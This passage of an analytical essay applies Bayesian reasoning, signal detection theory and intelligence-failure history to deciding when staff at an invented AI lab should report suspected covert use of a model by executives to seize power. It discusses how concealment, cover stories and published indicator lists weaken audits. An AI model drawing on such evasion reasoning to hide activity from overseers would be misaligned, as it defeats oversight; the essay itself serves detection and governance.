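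Better mathematics would not necessarily have saved her. During the public debate, the econometrician Aart de Vos did a Bayesian calculation that started from a 1 in 100,000 chance that she was a murderer. He used likelihood ratios of 7,000 for the incidents, 50 for toxic substances in two patients' blood, 5 for a diary entry about giving in to a "compulsion", and ½ for the fact that she never confessed. Treating these as independent, he got odds of 8.75 to 1 in favour of guilt, or a probability of roughly 90%. He rightly presented this as a reason *not* to convict. But people had interpreted the diary and the blood tests in light of the roster. If each deserved a ratio of only 1.5, the same calculation would give a probability of about 7%.

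Green and colleagues use an invented ward to show how a small bias can exaggerate a rise in suspicious deaths. Deaths on the ward double from 100 to 200 a year after an innocent nurse arrives, for reasons unconnected with her. Unbiased experts would call 10% of the deaths suspicious in both years, so the number of suspicious deaths would double from 10 to 20. If the experts instead call 15% suspicious when they associate a death with the nurse and 5% when they don't, the number rises from 5 to 30, a sixfold increase.

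A lab could easily do the same thing to its executives. Once a rumour spreads about the five of them, every missing form in their department looks like an indication of wrongdoing, and nobody checks for missing forms elsewhere. Green and colleagues recommend temporarily withholding potentially biasing facts from some of the people assessing the evidence. A lab could remove names and departments from its records of access changes and monitoring exemptions, add a sample from the rest of the company, and then have someone classify them.

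### Comparing explanations in a matrix

Intelligence analysts have a well-known procedure for keeping rival explanations in view, *analysis of competing hypotheses*, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. It has eight steps:

1. List every reasonable explanation, including the dull ones.
2. List the evidence, including things you would expect to see and haven't.
3. Draw a matrix with explanations as columns and evidence as rows. Work across each row, marking whether the item fits each explanation.
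4. Remove rows that fit every explanation equally well, and reconsider the columns.
5. Rank the explanations by how much evidence counts *against* each one.
6. Check whether the ranking depends on one or two items that could be wrong.
7. Report the whole ranking, not just the winner.
8. Write down what future events would change it.

This small matrix for the engineer's lab includes some further invented findings. A score of 0 means the evidence fits the explanation or is neutral, −1 means it is inconsistent, and −2 means it is strongly inconsistent.

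| Evidence | Lockdown after a break-in | Hiding a bad test result | Private use of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only five executives have access | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Security team cannot read the logs | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Computing job has no name or owner | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| No report of a break-in on file | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Directors received every test result on time | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **−4** | **−3** | **0** |

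The access notice started the affair, but it doesn't help distinguish between the explanations, so the engineer can delete that row. The missing report is probably the most useful row, because someone can ask for it.

The totals, however, are misleading. Private use of the model gets a perfect score because almost nothing contradicts a secret plan, whereas an honest lockdown implies definite predictions that can fail. The method also ignores base rates. Suppose each minus point means that the evidence is a third as probable under that explanation. The four-point gap between lockdown and private use then favors private use by a factor of 3^4, or 81. If honest lockdowns are 450 times as common as private use, a lockdown is still more than five times as likely, despite having the worst score. Two rows with the same cause would also count as two separate points against an explanation.

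Experiments on whether the procedure improves judgment are discouraging. Researchers gave 50 British intelligence analysts a made-up case about a detained man who belonged to one of four tribes. The analysts knew how large each tribe was and how common twelve characteristics were in each, so their answers could be compared with a correct one. Half had just been trained in competing hypotheses and had to use the method. Their probabilities were slightly less accurate than the other half's, and less consistent with one another. The researchers got better results by adjusting each analyst's probabilities afterwards so that they added up properly, and averaging them across analysts.

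This is reasonable evidence against the scoring system but weaker evidence against drawing up a table, because about 80% of the untrained analysts made one without being told to. The trained analysts also mostly ignored the instruction to count only inconsistent evidence. In a separate experiment with 191 law students, training in the method made no difference to how guilty they thought a suspect was. Trained and untrained students both mostly chose questions that could clear him.

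The older results that Artner and colleagues collected are mixed. In a 2004 experiment, the method reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only in people who were not professional analysts. In the 2000 experiment mentioned earlier, accuracy improved markedly in only one of the two tests.

None of these experiments involved a company whose staff could request documents. The argument for using the matrix in a lab is that it makes people write down the innocent explanations and notice which record would settle the question. They can do both without calculating the totals.

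### Irrelevant facts and simple scores

People who combine evidence in their heads make the opposite mistake too, and let worthless information weaken a strong sign. Psychologists call this the *dilution effect*. Karl Hackenbrack found it among auditors in *Implications of Seemingly Irrelevant Evidence in Audit Judgment* (1992). Their assessments of a client's exposure to fraudulent reporting became less extreme when he added facts that had no real bearing on that exposure.

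Facts like these should change nothing, but people seem to average their impressions instead of multiplying them. If the engineer tells a director about the sealed logs, and adds that the chief executive has been with the company for eight years and recently moved the security team to a new floor, the director may well end up less worried than if she had heard only about the logs. The absent signs discussed above are different, because a clean check of something that a plan would probably disturb is evidence of innocence.

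One remedy is to decide in advance which facts count and add them up mechanically. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty comparisons of expert judgment with statistical formulas, and the formulas did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies in medicine and psychology and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The experts were clearly better in only eight studies.

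The formula can be very crude. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes argued that the choice of weights often hardly matters, as long as each factor counts in the right direction. In one of his examples, graduate admissions at the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the students (0 is useless and 1 is perfect). Adding up test scores, earlier grades and the quality of the student's previous college, with equal weights, gave a correlation of 0.48.

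That is encouraging for a lab, which has no past cases from which to calculate weights. But a lab also has no outcomes against which to check a score for covert power grabs, whereas Dawes could check his sums against how the students turned out. A lab that used equal weights would therefore rely on a general pattern from other fields and on its own guess about which factors matter.

A slightly better score uses Bayes' rule, adding the logarithms of the likelihood ratios instead of multiplying the ratios. It starts at −2.7, which represents a base rate of 1 in 500. Each sign that is ten times more likely if there is a plan than if there isn't adds one point, and each sign that is about three times more likely adds half a point. Each sign that a plan would usually produce, but that someone has looked for and not found, subtracts 0.4. A total of 0 means even odds, and each further point multiplies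 the odds by ten. The engineer's three independent signs add 3 points, for a total of 0.3, or odds of 2 to 1, as before. If the signs mostly share a cause, she should give only one of them a full point and each of the others about 0.2.

The lab would be guessing most of these numbers, so the score is better for deciding which of a dozen odd events to look at first than for deciding whether anyone is guilty. The lab should also allow for exceptions. Meehl's example was a man who, according to a formula, will probably go to the cinema tonight, but who has just broken his leg. An authenticated email in which an executive orders staff to keep a test result from the board is this kind of exception, and it should not be treated as just one more point in the score.

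### A rule for combinations

Several signs together should persuade an investigator when they have different causes and come from different sources, and when no single rival explanation accounts for them all.

The case of Harold Shipman, an English doctor convicted in 2000 of murdering 15 patients, meets all three conditions. Other doctors had noticed that an unusual number of his patients were dying, and in 1998 the police investigated but found too little to charge him. The high death rate by itself could have meant that his patients were older or sicker than most. Then the police learned that someone had altered patients' wills in suspicious circumstances to leave their assets to Shipman, and investigators went on to find lethal doses of sedatives and falsified medical records. Having older or sicker patients would not explain the altered wills. The evidence also came from separate sources,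 and the wills would have looked suspicious even to someone who didn't know about the death rate.

To check whether reports come from different sources, the investigator traces each one back to whoever first saw the event. If three colleagues tell the engineer that the logs are sealed, and all three heard it from the same administrator, she has only one sign. She also needs to know what each observer had already heard. An evaluator who notices an outdated model before hearing a rumour is a better witness than one who looks for irregularities because of it.

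An investigator should test rival explanations together as well as one at a time. Grabo's determined sceptic can always find a separate excuse for each sign, but three unrelated excuses are much less likely to all be true than one is. So the investigator should look for a single ordinary event that would explain most of the signs, then find out whether it happened. In the engineer's case, that event is a break-in. If the security team can show her a dated incident report that explains the logs, the computing job and the older test version, she has very little evidence left. If there was no break-in and the three teams each give a different reason, or none, the probability that her suspicion is right is much closer to the 67% than to the 4%.

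## When to raise the alarm

Suppose the engineer puts the probability of a covert plan at 4%. Whether she should write to a director also depends on how much harm she would do by accusing honest executives, and how much by keeping quiet about dishonest ones. For the same reason, people who wouldn't carry an umbrella for a 4% chance of rain would still refuse to board a plane with a 4% chance of crashing.

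Signal detection theory separates the quality of the evidence from the decision to act on it. *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011) recommends it to intelligence agencies, which rarely track the accuracy of their forecasts and so tend to be judged on a few famous failures.

### How good the evidence is

If an auditor gave every lab a suspicion score each year, honest labs' scores would vary, because some have break-ins or bad paperwork. Their scores would form a bell-shaped curve. Labs with a covert plan would form a second curve, centered on higher scores. The two curves would overlap, so a middling score could come from either kind of lab.

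*Sensitivity*, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations (the usual unit for how widely scores spread). At a d′ of 0, the curves coincide and the score is useless. Scurich, John and Burns, in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, calculate the error rates for a cut-off halfway between the peaks. The auditor would misjudge about 30% of each group at a d′ of 1, and about 15% at a d′ of 2. They also list published values for real tests, including 0.8 for eyewitnesses identifying faces, 1.0 for tornado forecasts and 2.0 for a blood test for prostate cancer. Values of 3 or more are rare.

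The auditor also has to choose a threshold, the score at which she raises the alarm. A lower threshold gives her more hits and more false alarms. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. For a useless score the curve is a straight diagonal, and the more accurate the score, the further the curve bends towards the corner with all hits and no false alarms.

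The polygraph example and the sealed logs happen to fall on almost the same curve:

| Test | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph, sensitive setting | 80% | 16% | 1.8 |
| Sealed logs | 60% | 6% | 1.8 |
| Polygraph, strict setting | 20% | 0.4% | 1.8 |

d′ is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, after each is converted into standard deviations. For the sealed logs, the 60% hit rate converts to 0.25 and the 6% false-alarm rate to −1.55, so d′ is 0.25 − (−1.55) = 1.8.

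The measure d′, which describes how well a detector separates real plots from honest requests, helps a board tell a poor detector from a badly placed threshold. Suppose the board tests its security teams with staged plots. Two teams are equally good at telling plots from honest requests, but one catches 20% of the plots and almost never flags an honest request, while the other catches 80% and flags 16% of honest requests. The first looks useless and the second looks paranoid, but the board could make either behave like the other by telling it which mistake to avoid more. A third team catches 60% of the plots and flags 40% of honest requests, which gives it a d′ of only 0.5. If the board told that team to cut its false alarms to 6%, it would catch only about 15% of the plots, so it needs better evidence, such as access to the logs.

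People often change their thresholds for raising the alarm after a mistake. In May 1987 the crew of an American warship, the USS Stark, tracked an Iraqi jet without judging it hostile, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. Fourteen months later the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland suspects that the first disaster had made commanders in the Gulf more afraid of missing a real threat, and sees the same pattern in the false claims about Iraqi weapons that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both explanations are conjecture, though experiments show that people shift their thresholds when the consequences of mistakes change. A lab's board would do better to set its thresholds during a quiet period than just after a scandal.

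### Where to put the threshold

The best threshold is the one that costs least on average. Scurich and colleagues use a standard formula for it to decide which airline passengers can go through lighter screening. For the engineer, the same formula means acting when

*likelihood ratio > odds of innocence × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)*

The odds of innocence before she considers the evidence are 499 to 1 at the invented base rate of 1 in 500.

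Counting cases shows why the formula works. At that base rate, there are about 50 innocent companies with sealed logs for every guilty one. Raising the alarm in all 51 cases would cause 50 false alarms, while never raising it would miss the one guilty company. Raising the alarm is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 50 times as bad as a false alarm. If it is 100 times as bad, the formula gives a bar of about 5, and the sealed logs, with a likelihood ratio of 10, justify the alarm. If it is 10 times as bad, the bar is about 50 and the logs fall short of it.

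Two colleagues could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to raise the alarm, because one thinks missing real wrongdoing is 100 times worse than a false alarm and the other thinks it is 10 times worse. They would save time by discussing that difference instead of the logs.

The harm counted for a miss should include only what speaking up would have prevented. If a report to the board has a one-in-five chance of stopping the plan, a miss that is 100 times as bad as a false alarm counts as only 20 times as bad. The bar for raising the alarm then rises to about 25, and the sealed logs no longer meet it.

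Ordinary misconduct is more common, so much weaker evidence is enough to justify raising the alarm. With a base rate of 10%, the odds of innocence are 9 to 1. If failing to report a hidden test result is only three times as bad as troubling a director for nothing, the evidence has to be at least three times (9 ÷ 3) as likely under guilt as under innocence. The sealed logs easily meet that threshold.

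### A different bar for each response

She has options besides silence and a public accusation. A false alarm that makes headlines does a great deal of harm, but she can record a suspicion in her own notebook with almost none. The table applies the formula to five responses to a suspected covert plan, using invented cost ratios and the same base rate of 1 in 500.

| Response | How many times worse a miss is than a false alarm | Likelihood ratio needed | Probability needed |
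|---|---|---|---|
| Private, dated note | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.02% |
| Question to a manager or the security team | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Report to the board | 100 | 5 | 1% |
| Report to government | 10 | 50 | 9% |
| Public accusation | ¼ | 2,000 | 80% |

Publicly accusing an innocent executive is a worse mistake than failing to publicly accuse a guilty one. Someone who suspects wrongdoing could already have reported it to the government before going public, so the only harm from not going public is whatever a public accusation would have prevented beyond that report.

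The notice she received on Monday has a likelihood ratio of about 1, which is enough to justify making a note and asking a question. The sealed logs justify a report to the board. If a break-in could explain the sealed logs, the unnamed computing job and the outdated test version, their combined ratio is only 22.5, which still justifies no more than a report to the board. If the three signs are independent, their combined ratio is 1,000, which justifies going to the government but not to the newspapers.

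The bar for a note is so low that she should write one whenever access to a model changes, even if nothing seems wrong. If the base rate were 1 in 50, all the bars would be about ten times lower, and the sealed logs alone would justify a report to the government.

If the bar for raising the alarm is fixed, an executive who knows it can stay just below it. American airport security has a similar problem, because passengers might learn what earns them lighter screening. According to Scurich and colleagues, officials therefore select passengers for lighter screening partly at random, so that nobody can count on it. A board could likewise look into a few randomly chosen cases below its bar.

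### Who pays for false alarms

The search for Soviet spies inside the CIA in the 1960s shows how much harm false alarms can do. James Angleton ran the agency's counterintelligence, its defence against enemy spies, from 1954 to 1974. He had good reasons to be suspicious. His friend Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer, turned out to be a Soviet agent, and Soviet intelligence had penetrated other Western services too. In *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors*, a review of the case, CIA historian Robarge (2009) considers Angleton justified in presuming that the CIA also had a traitor.

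His main source was Anatoliy Golitsyn, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, who defected in December 1961. *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* (Royden, 2011) draws on the CIA's internal studies to describe what followed. Golitsyn at first knew of only one Soviet agent in the CIA, "Sasha", who had worked in Germany and whose surname began with K and ended in "-ski". By late 1964, after theorising about KGB methods, he was claiming there were at least five and possibly as many as 30. The CIA gave him its personnel files so he could look for them.

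The accused were the first to suffer. Peter Karlow fell under suspicion partly because his surname at birth was Klibanski. The FBI investigated and concluded in 1963 that he wasn't Sasha, but the CIA pressed him to resign anyway. The real Sasha was a contract agent who had used the name Kopatskiy and had stopped working for the CIA in 1961. Suspicion also stalled the career of another officer, Richard Kovich, although no evidence against him ever emerged. Yuriy Nosenko, a later KGB defector whom Golitsyn called a plant, spent more than three years in isolation under interrogation before the CIA accepted that he was genuine.

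The agency's work suffered as well. Angleton thought the KGB controlled nearly every Soviet source, and veterans told Royden that this belief paralysed the recruitment of new ones. The sources he dismissed included Dimitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who became one of the most productive agents the CIA ever had. A false alarm at a lab could also undo a useful security measure. If a board reverses a restriction made in good faith because staff found it sinister, sixty people regain access to a model that may be very good at breaking into computer systems.

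Colleagues also lose trust in one another. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1992) pointed out that any large organisation depends on its members presuming each other loyal, and that a powerful unit whose job is to suspect everyone threatens this. The accuser can pay too. Angleton's own staff cleared David Murphy, a former head of the Soviet division, in 1970, and Angleton's refusal to accept it may have helped to end his career four years later. An engineer has much less power than he had, and one mistaken report could cost her her job. (The law protects only some of those who report.)

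The total damage is disputed. Deseret News' *20-Year Search for CIA Moles Was Shattering* cites the journalist David Wise's figure of more than 120 careers damaged or destroyed. Angleton's defenders insist that he protected far more than he harmed, according to The Intercept's *How the CIA Writes History* (2016). Nobody has found another Soviet agent who was inside the CIA in his time, which supports their view, though he may not deserve the credit. Robarge thinks Wise exaggerates in saying that the hunt "shattered" the agency, but agrees that it did more damage than Sasha did.

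Angleton's evidence was a bigger problem than his low threshold. He and Golitsyn reasoned that Nosenko was a plant, and that any Soviet source who vouched for him must be a plant too. But a genuine source would also have vouched for Nosenko, so the vouching had a likelihood ratio of about 1. A higher threshold would have spared some innocent people, but it wouldn't have made the method better at finding a spy.

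Robarge writes that an "anti-Angleton orthodoxy" quickly set in at the CIA after Angleton left. In 1985, CIA officer Aldrich Ames began selling secrets to the KGB, and the agency took almost nine years to catch him. This looks like another threshold that moved too far after a painful mistake, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

*The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* (Beneish and Vorst) compared seven statistical models for predicting company fraud, weighing the benefit of catching a fraud against the cost of flagging an honest company. Even the best models flagged more than 100 honest companies for each fraudulent one. By the formula above, acting on such a flag is worthwhile only if missing a fraud costs over 100 times as much as a false alarm. For auditors, none of the seven models was worth using, even among companies where misreporting was more likely.

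The results were different for investors, for whom the M-score was worth using, as was the F-score at its higher cut-offs. Newer models caught nearly twice as many frauds as the M-score, according to the Kelley School of Business, but raised so many more false alarms that they were worse value. Beneish, who teaches at Kelley, designed the M-score, so he had some interest in this result. The results for investors and auditors probably differ partly because an investor who wrongly suspects a company can just sell its shares, while an auditor has to do extra work and may lose the client. Similarly, a sign strong enough for a lab's security team to act on could be too weak for its board.

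### Crying wolf

False alarms also make people less likely to believe the next warning, and this can happen even when the earlier warnings were right. Grabo recounts that Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe in the first months of the Second World War, often at the last minute. Some of the warnings came from the deputy head of German military intelligence and were accurate when he gave them. But each date passed without an attack, and the French and Dutch failed to alert their forces for the real one on 10 May 1940.

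An adversary can also produce false alarms on purpose. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes how Egypt held yearly military exercises near the Suez Canal from the late 1960s, so Israeli analysts got used to seeing troops gather there. In October 1973 the exercise turned into an invasion. If a lab restricts its models every few months, for good reasons or bad, its staff will also stop asking why.

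Experiments suggest that people respond less often to unreliable alarms, but that telling them the probability of the event helps. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave volunteers a task to do while alarms of varying reliability went off. About nine in ten responded roughly as often as the alarms were genuine. Directors who did the same with sealed logs would look into about one report in fifty. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people decide whether to salt a town's icy roads, with advice from a system that sometimes gave false alarms. Slightly reducing the false alarms made little difference, but showing people the probability of frost led them to follow the advice more often and make better decisions. The participants were students with little at stake, so the numbers may not apply to directors. Still, the engineer would probably keep more credibility if she wrote "I think there is about a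 2% chance of something very serious, and an even chance of something you should know about" than if she simply raised the alarm.

A lower threshold can stop fewer plots than a higher one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose staff report every appearance of any of 20 indicators, each of which turns up in 6% of years without a plot. The board then gets about six false alarms in five years (20 × 0.06 × 5). If each one makes directors a tenth less likely to act on the next, the chance that they act on a real alarm after five years is 0.9^6, or 53%, so they would stop at most 53% of plots. A stricter rule that catches only 70% of plots but gives one false alarm in five years would stop 0.9 × 70%, or 63%.

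### When a miss would be a catastrophe

Some people would say this is far too cautious, because a successful power grab might be permanent, while five executives can recover from an unfair accusation. If the power grab is 10,000 times as bad as the unfair accusation, the bar falls to 0.05, and almost anything justifies an accusation.

But "almost anything" includes evidence of innocence. Open logs have a likelihood ratio of about 0.43, well above the 0.05 threshold, so the engineer would have to accuse the executives even after finding their logs in perfect order. She would also have to accuse the leaders of every lab every year. These numbers would justify routine audits of every lab, but accusations made that often would soon be worthless.

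The argument also ignores that false alarms can make a successful power grab more likely by making later warnings less effective. Suppose one false accusation lowers the chance of stopping a later attempt by 10 percentage points, and there is a 2% chance of such an attempt over the next decade. The accusation then does at least 0.1 × 0.02, or 1/500, of the expected harm of a catastrophe. So a miss can't be more than 500 times as bad as a false alarm, however terrible the catastrophe is. If the chance of a later attempt were 20%, the limit would be 50 times, and the bar for an accusation would be about 10. People should therefore be more careful with their credibility when later attempts look more likely.

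An auditor can also often ask questions instead of making an accusation. In the earlier example, an auditor who looked into every case of sealed logs in 5,000 lab-years would find 299 innocent cases and six guilty ones. Suppose she asks each company for a dated incident report and checks it with someone outside the favoured group. If this clears 90% of the innocent companies and wrongly clears one guilty one, 30 innocent and five guilty cases remain. The probability of a plan in those cases is now 14%, up from 2%, which is high enough for a report to the government according to the table above.

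People who favour a low threshold reasonably reply that inquiry takes time and some harm is irreversible. Copple argues that military planners who wait for unambiguous warning may never get it. Israel had counted on 48 hours' clear notice before a war and called up only some of its reserves on the morning of the 1973 attack. The American commanders in Hawaii received a war warning ten days before the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor and were still waiting for something more definite when the attack came. Copple chose two famous disasters, so her cases can't show how often equally ambiguous warnings came to nothing, but they show that waiting can do harm. At a lab, the evidence might become clear only once the executives no longer needed anyone's permission.

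But in both of Grabo's cases, someone could have taken a useful step without accusing anyone. About an hour before the attack on Pearl Harbor, radar operators reported a large group of aircraft. The officer on duty assumed they were American bombers and did not radio them to check. Grabo thinks even a 10% probability of an attack would probably have been enough to get the fleet dispersed, which would have done little harm if no attack came. She also warns that analysts who always present the worst case lose all credibility. Davis (2003), writing for a CIA research centre, similarly argues that analysts should try to limit damage more than to predict correctly, because officials remember false warnings and hesitate to pay for precautions that may prove unnecessary.

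The risk of irreversible harm is therefore a good reason to act early, but mainly to take protective steps that honest executives could accept. A board could restore the security team's access to the logs, require a second person to approve changes to the model, preserve the records, or delay an update to a government system by a week. The board can justify each step on weak evidence, because the step would do little harm if the executives are innocent and could stop them if they are not.

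Sometimes no such step is available. If the executives control the logs, the directors won't meet, and an irreversible change is due tonight, the engineer may have to choose between an accusation and silence. A very low bar for raising the alarm could then be right. But if the sealed logs are her only evidence, an accusation would be wrong about 50 times out of 51, and she should tell whoever she warns how uncertain she is.

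## What leaders can hide and what staff can pool

The estimate that the engineer would be wrong 50 times out of 51 assumes that guilty executives don't try to hide what they did. Real ones probably do, which weakens her evidence whether or not she finds the sign she is looking for.

### How concealment changes the arithmetic

Suppose guilty executives hide the sealed logs two times in three, so observers see this sign in 20% of guilty years instead of 60%. Honest executives have no reason to hide theirs, so the sign still appears in 6% of innocent years. The base rate is still 1 in 500.

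| | Nothing hidden | Sign hidden two times in three |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty years in which observers see the sign | 60% | 20% |
| Innocent years in which they see it | 6% | 6% |
| Likelihood ratio if they see it | 10 | 3.3 |
| Probability of a plan if they see it | 2% | 0.7% |
| Likelihood ratio if they look and don't see it | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Probability of a plan if they look and don't see it | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 590 |

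A clean check now lowers the odds of a plan by only 15%, when before it more than halved them. Finding the sign is also weaker evidence of a plan than it was. By the thresholds in the last section, sealed logs would still justify asking the security team about them, but would no longer justify a report to the board.

The effect is much larger across a whole list of signs. If guilty executives hide nothing, auditors who check for 20 signs are about 2,000 times more likely to find exactly three when the executives are innocent than when they are guilty. If guilty executives hide each sign two times in three, the same result is about 2.4 times more likely when they are guilty. The probability of a plan is still only about 0.5%, because plans are so rare. Allowing for concealment therefore gives little reason to suspect anyone, but it removes most of the reassurance of a clean audit.

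A spotless record isn't grounds for suspicion. Even if guilty executives were so careful that they showed the sign in only 3% of years, half as often as honest ones, a year without it would have a likelihood ratio of just 97 ÷ 94, or 1.03. The Dutch judges in Lucia de Berk's case took missing evidence as proof of her cunning, but it could have added almost nothing to the case against her.

A cover story leaves the sign visible but gives people an innocent reason for it. If staff believe that a leak inquiry is under way, they can infer almost nothing from sealed logs, whether or not the inquiry is real.

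### The exercises of October 1973

The historian Azar Gat points out in *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, an article for the Israeli security institute INSS, that Israel could clearly see Egyptian and Syrian forces massing in September and early October 1973. Israeli analysts took the Egyptian build-up for another of the yearly exercises near the Suez Canal. Israel's military intelligence service thought the Syrians were bracing for an Israeli attack after Israel shot down 12 of their aircraft on 13 September. Israel thus had two unrelated explanations for simultaneous build-ups, when a joint attack would have explained both.

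The service's belief that Egypt would not start a war it could not win later became known as the "conception". According to INSS, it rested on Egypt's inability to bomb deep inside Israel. Such a belief implies a low prior probability of war, which may be reasonable, but it becomes dangerous when analysts use it to dismiss evidence that should change it.

American analysts made the same mistake despite having better evidence. According to the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013), a report from mid-September said that Egyptian and Syrian officers had planned a joint operation in which forces would move "under the guise of training". A real exercise could not explain that report, which said the training was a cover. Another report, on 29 September, described a Syrian plan to attack the Golan Heights with at least four divisions. The agencies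 still judged a major war unlikely on 4 October, the day the Soviet Union, which armed both countries, began flying its advisers' families home. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

The CIA history nevertheless says the exercise theory was reasonable at the time, partly because Egypt's President Sadat had repeatedly threatened war for two years without starting one. The usual account of the conception also has critics. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* traces that account to the postwar commission of inquiry, and notes that nobody can plan without working assumptions. Gat doubts that closed minds explain much, because surprise attacks have succeeded against very different leaders and agencies. But a habit of mind they all shared could still be part of the explanation.

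At an AI lab, a "temporary security restriction" could easily serve the same purpose as the exercise. The fixed belief might be that the chief executive would never do such a thing, or that current models are too weak to help anyone seize power. The second belief may be true this year but false in two years. Directors who rely on it should write down what would change their minds and when they will review it.

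### Whether anyone can eliminate warning failures

Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that better organisation cannot prevent intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous and reforms introduced after one disaster decay before the next. Popular remedies also create problems. For example, an appointed devil's advocate is easy to ignore because everyone knows that disagreeing is his job. Betts blamed most major failures on leaders, who often hear a correct warning and dismiss it.

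According to one of his footnotes, Israel's commanders thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than they did that October. When none came in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility, and he could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right. He adds in another footnote that an attacker who sees that the defenders are ready may call off the attack, and anyone tallying warnings may then count this one as a false alarm. The engineer's warning could look false in the same way if the executives quietly dropped a plan because a director had asked about it.

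Gat goes further, listing 13 20th-century attempts to start a war by surprise and saying that all succeeded. But his list includes only attacks that went ahead. He replies that a perfect record would be remarkable even if some attackers had waited for a better moment. Perhaps it would, but the list still can't show how many attacks a timely warning prevented. In a reply, *Strategic Surprise* (INSS, 2025), Avner Barnea points to a warning that worked. Israel's foreign intelligence service predicted the fall of the Shah of Iran about a year ahead, and the government stockpiled oil.

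Erik Dahl, a former US Navy intelligence officer, answers Betts more directly. In *Interview with Assoc. Prof. Erik J. Dahl* (2024), he says that warnings prevent attacks when they are precise and leaders trust the people who bring them. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, his main comparison is between Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway six months later. Intelligence officers gave warnings before both, but commanders listened only before Midway. Dahl has also studied failed terrorist plots. Police work and tips stopped most of them, and he thinks complicated plots are the most likely to fail because they need more people, time and planning.

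The last finding is encouraging for a lab only while a plot there needs many people, and AI agents could replace many of the human witnesses. The comparison with Midway doesn't really refute Betts, since he would say that nobody can guarantee receptive leaders. But a board can make a receptive response more likely by deciding in advance what it will do when a given report arrives, so less depends on the directors' mood that day.

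Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, suggests treating success as a matter of degree and scoring the analysis, the communication and the leaders' response separately. For example, Israeli intelligence expected no war, but the army was worried enough by what Syria *could* do that it raised the number of its tanks on the Golan Heights from 77 to 177. Gat credits the reinforcement with helping to save the Golan. Betts is probably right that no system will catch every plot, but a lab could prevent much of the harm by restoring access to logs even when the evidence is too weak to convince anyone of a plot.

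### Which signs survive concealment

Executives can't avoid leaving some signs, however careful they are, because their plan depends on the activity that produces them. Running a large model for months takes a lot of computing power, so an observer is likely to see heavy use in a year with wrongdoing. Honest labs also use enormous amounts, so it is more useful to check whether all the use is accounted for. An auditor could subtract the computing time used by named projects from the total the company paid for in a quarter, and ask for an explanation if the remainder is large.

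Records that leaders don't control also survive. Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to hold €1.9 billion in accounts in the Philippines. It collapsed in June 2020, soon after two banks there said that the documents supporting the claim were false. The Soviet evacuation in 1973 was a similar sign, because Egypt and Syria could control their own troops but not Moscow's decision to move Soviet families out. At an AI lab, such records include bills from cloud providers, customers' logs and the evaluators' own notes of which model version they tested. An auditor should get these directly from whoever holds them, because executives could have altered any copy that passed through them.

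Checks at random times help because nobody can prepare for them. Suppose an improper exemption is in force on 36 days of the year, or about 10% of the time. One inspection on a known date could easily miss it, but twelve inspections on random days would have a 72% chance (1 − 0.9^12) of finding it. The evidence that random audits change behaviour is encouraging but modest. Brazil's government chose towns for audit by public lottery, and *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) estimated that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8%. The effect may be weaker in a lab, because mayors caught by auditors faced courts and elections, while a lab's executives may face only their own board.

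### Whether to publish the list

If a lab publishes its indicators, more staff know what to look for, but executives also learn what to hide. Suppose that with a private list, a sign is visible in 60% of years with wrongdoing, and the few people who know the list notice a visible sign 30% of the time. They would catch the wrongdoing in 18% of those years. With a public list, staff might notice a visible sign 80% of the time. Even if executives hid the sign better, so that it was visible in only 40% of those years, staff would catch the wrongdoing in 32% of them. Publishing the list would catch less than keeping it private only if it cut visibility below 22.5%. It would also lead to more false alarms, because staff would more often notice the sign when it had an innocent cause.

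These figures are invented, but they suggest that the harm from publishing a warning sign depends on how easy the sign is to hide. Publishing it does little harm when a plan can't skip the step that produces it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* warns that details of a company's safeguards against insiders could serve as a roadmap for malicious insiders, and recommends giving those details to regulators in a confidential annex.

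A lab could reasonably tell all its staff the general rules, such as that every restriction needs an owner, a written reason and an end date. It could keep the dates of random checks and the exact thresholds private, but it would have to keep them from the executives as well. A list that the executives have approved and the staff have never seen is the worst arrangement, because only the people it is meant to watch can use it.

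### Signals scattered among offices

Even signs that nobody has hidden may be of little use if they are spread among different people. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the classic study of this problem, distinguishes *signals*, which point to what the enemy is about to do, from *noise*, the much larger mass of information that is irrelevant or points elsewhere. Before the Japanese attack in December 1941, American offices held many signals, but no single person or office had all of them.

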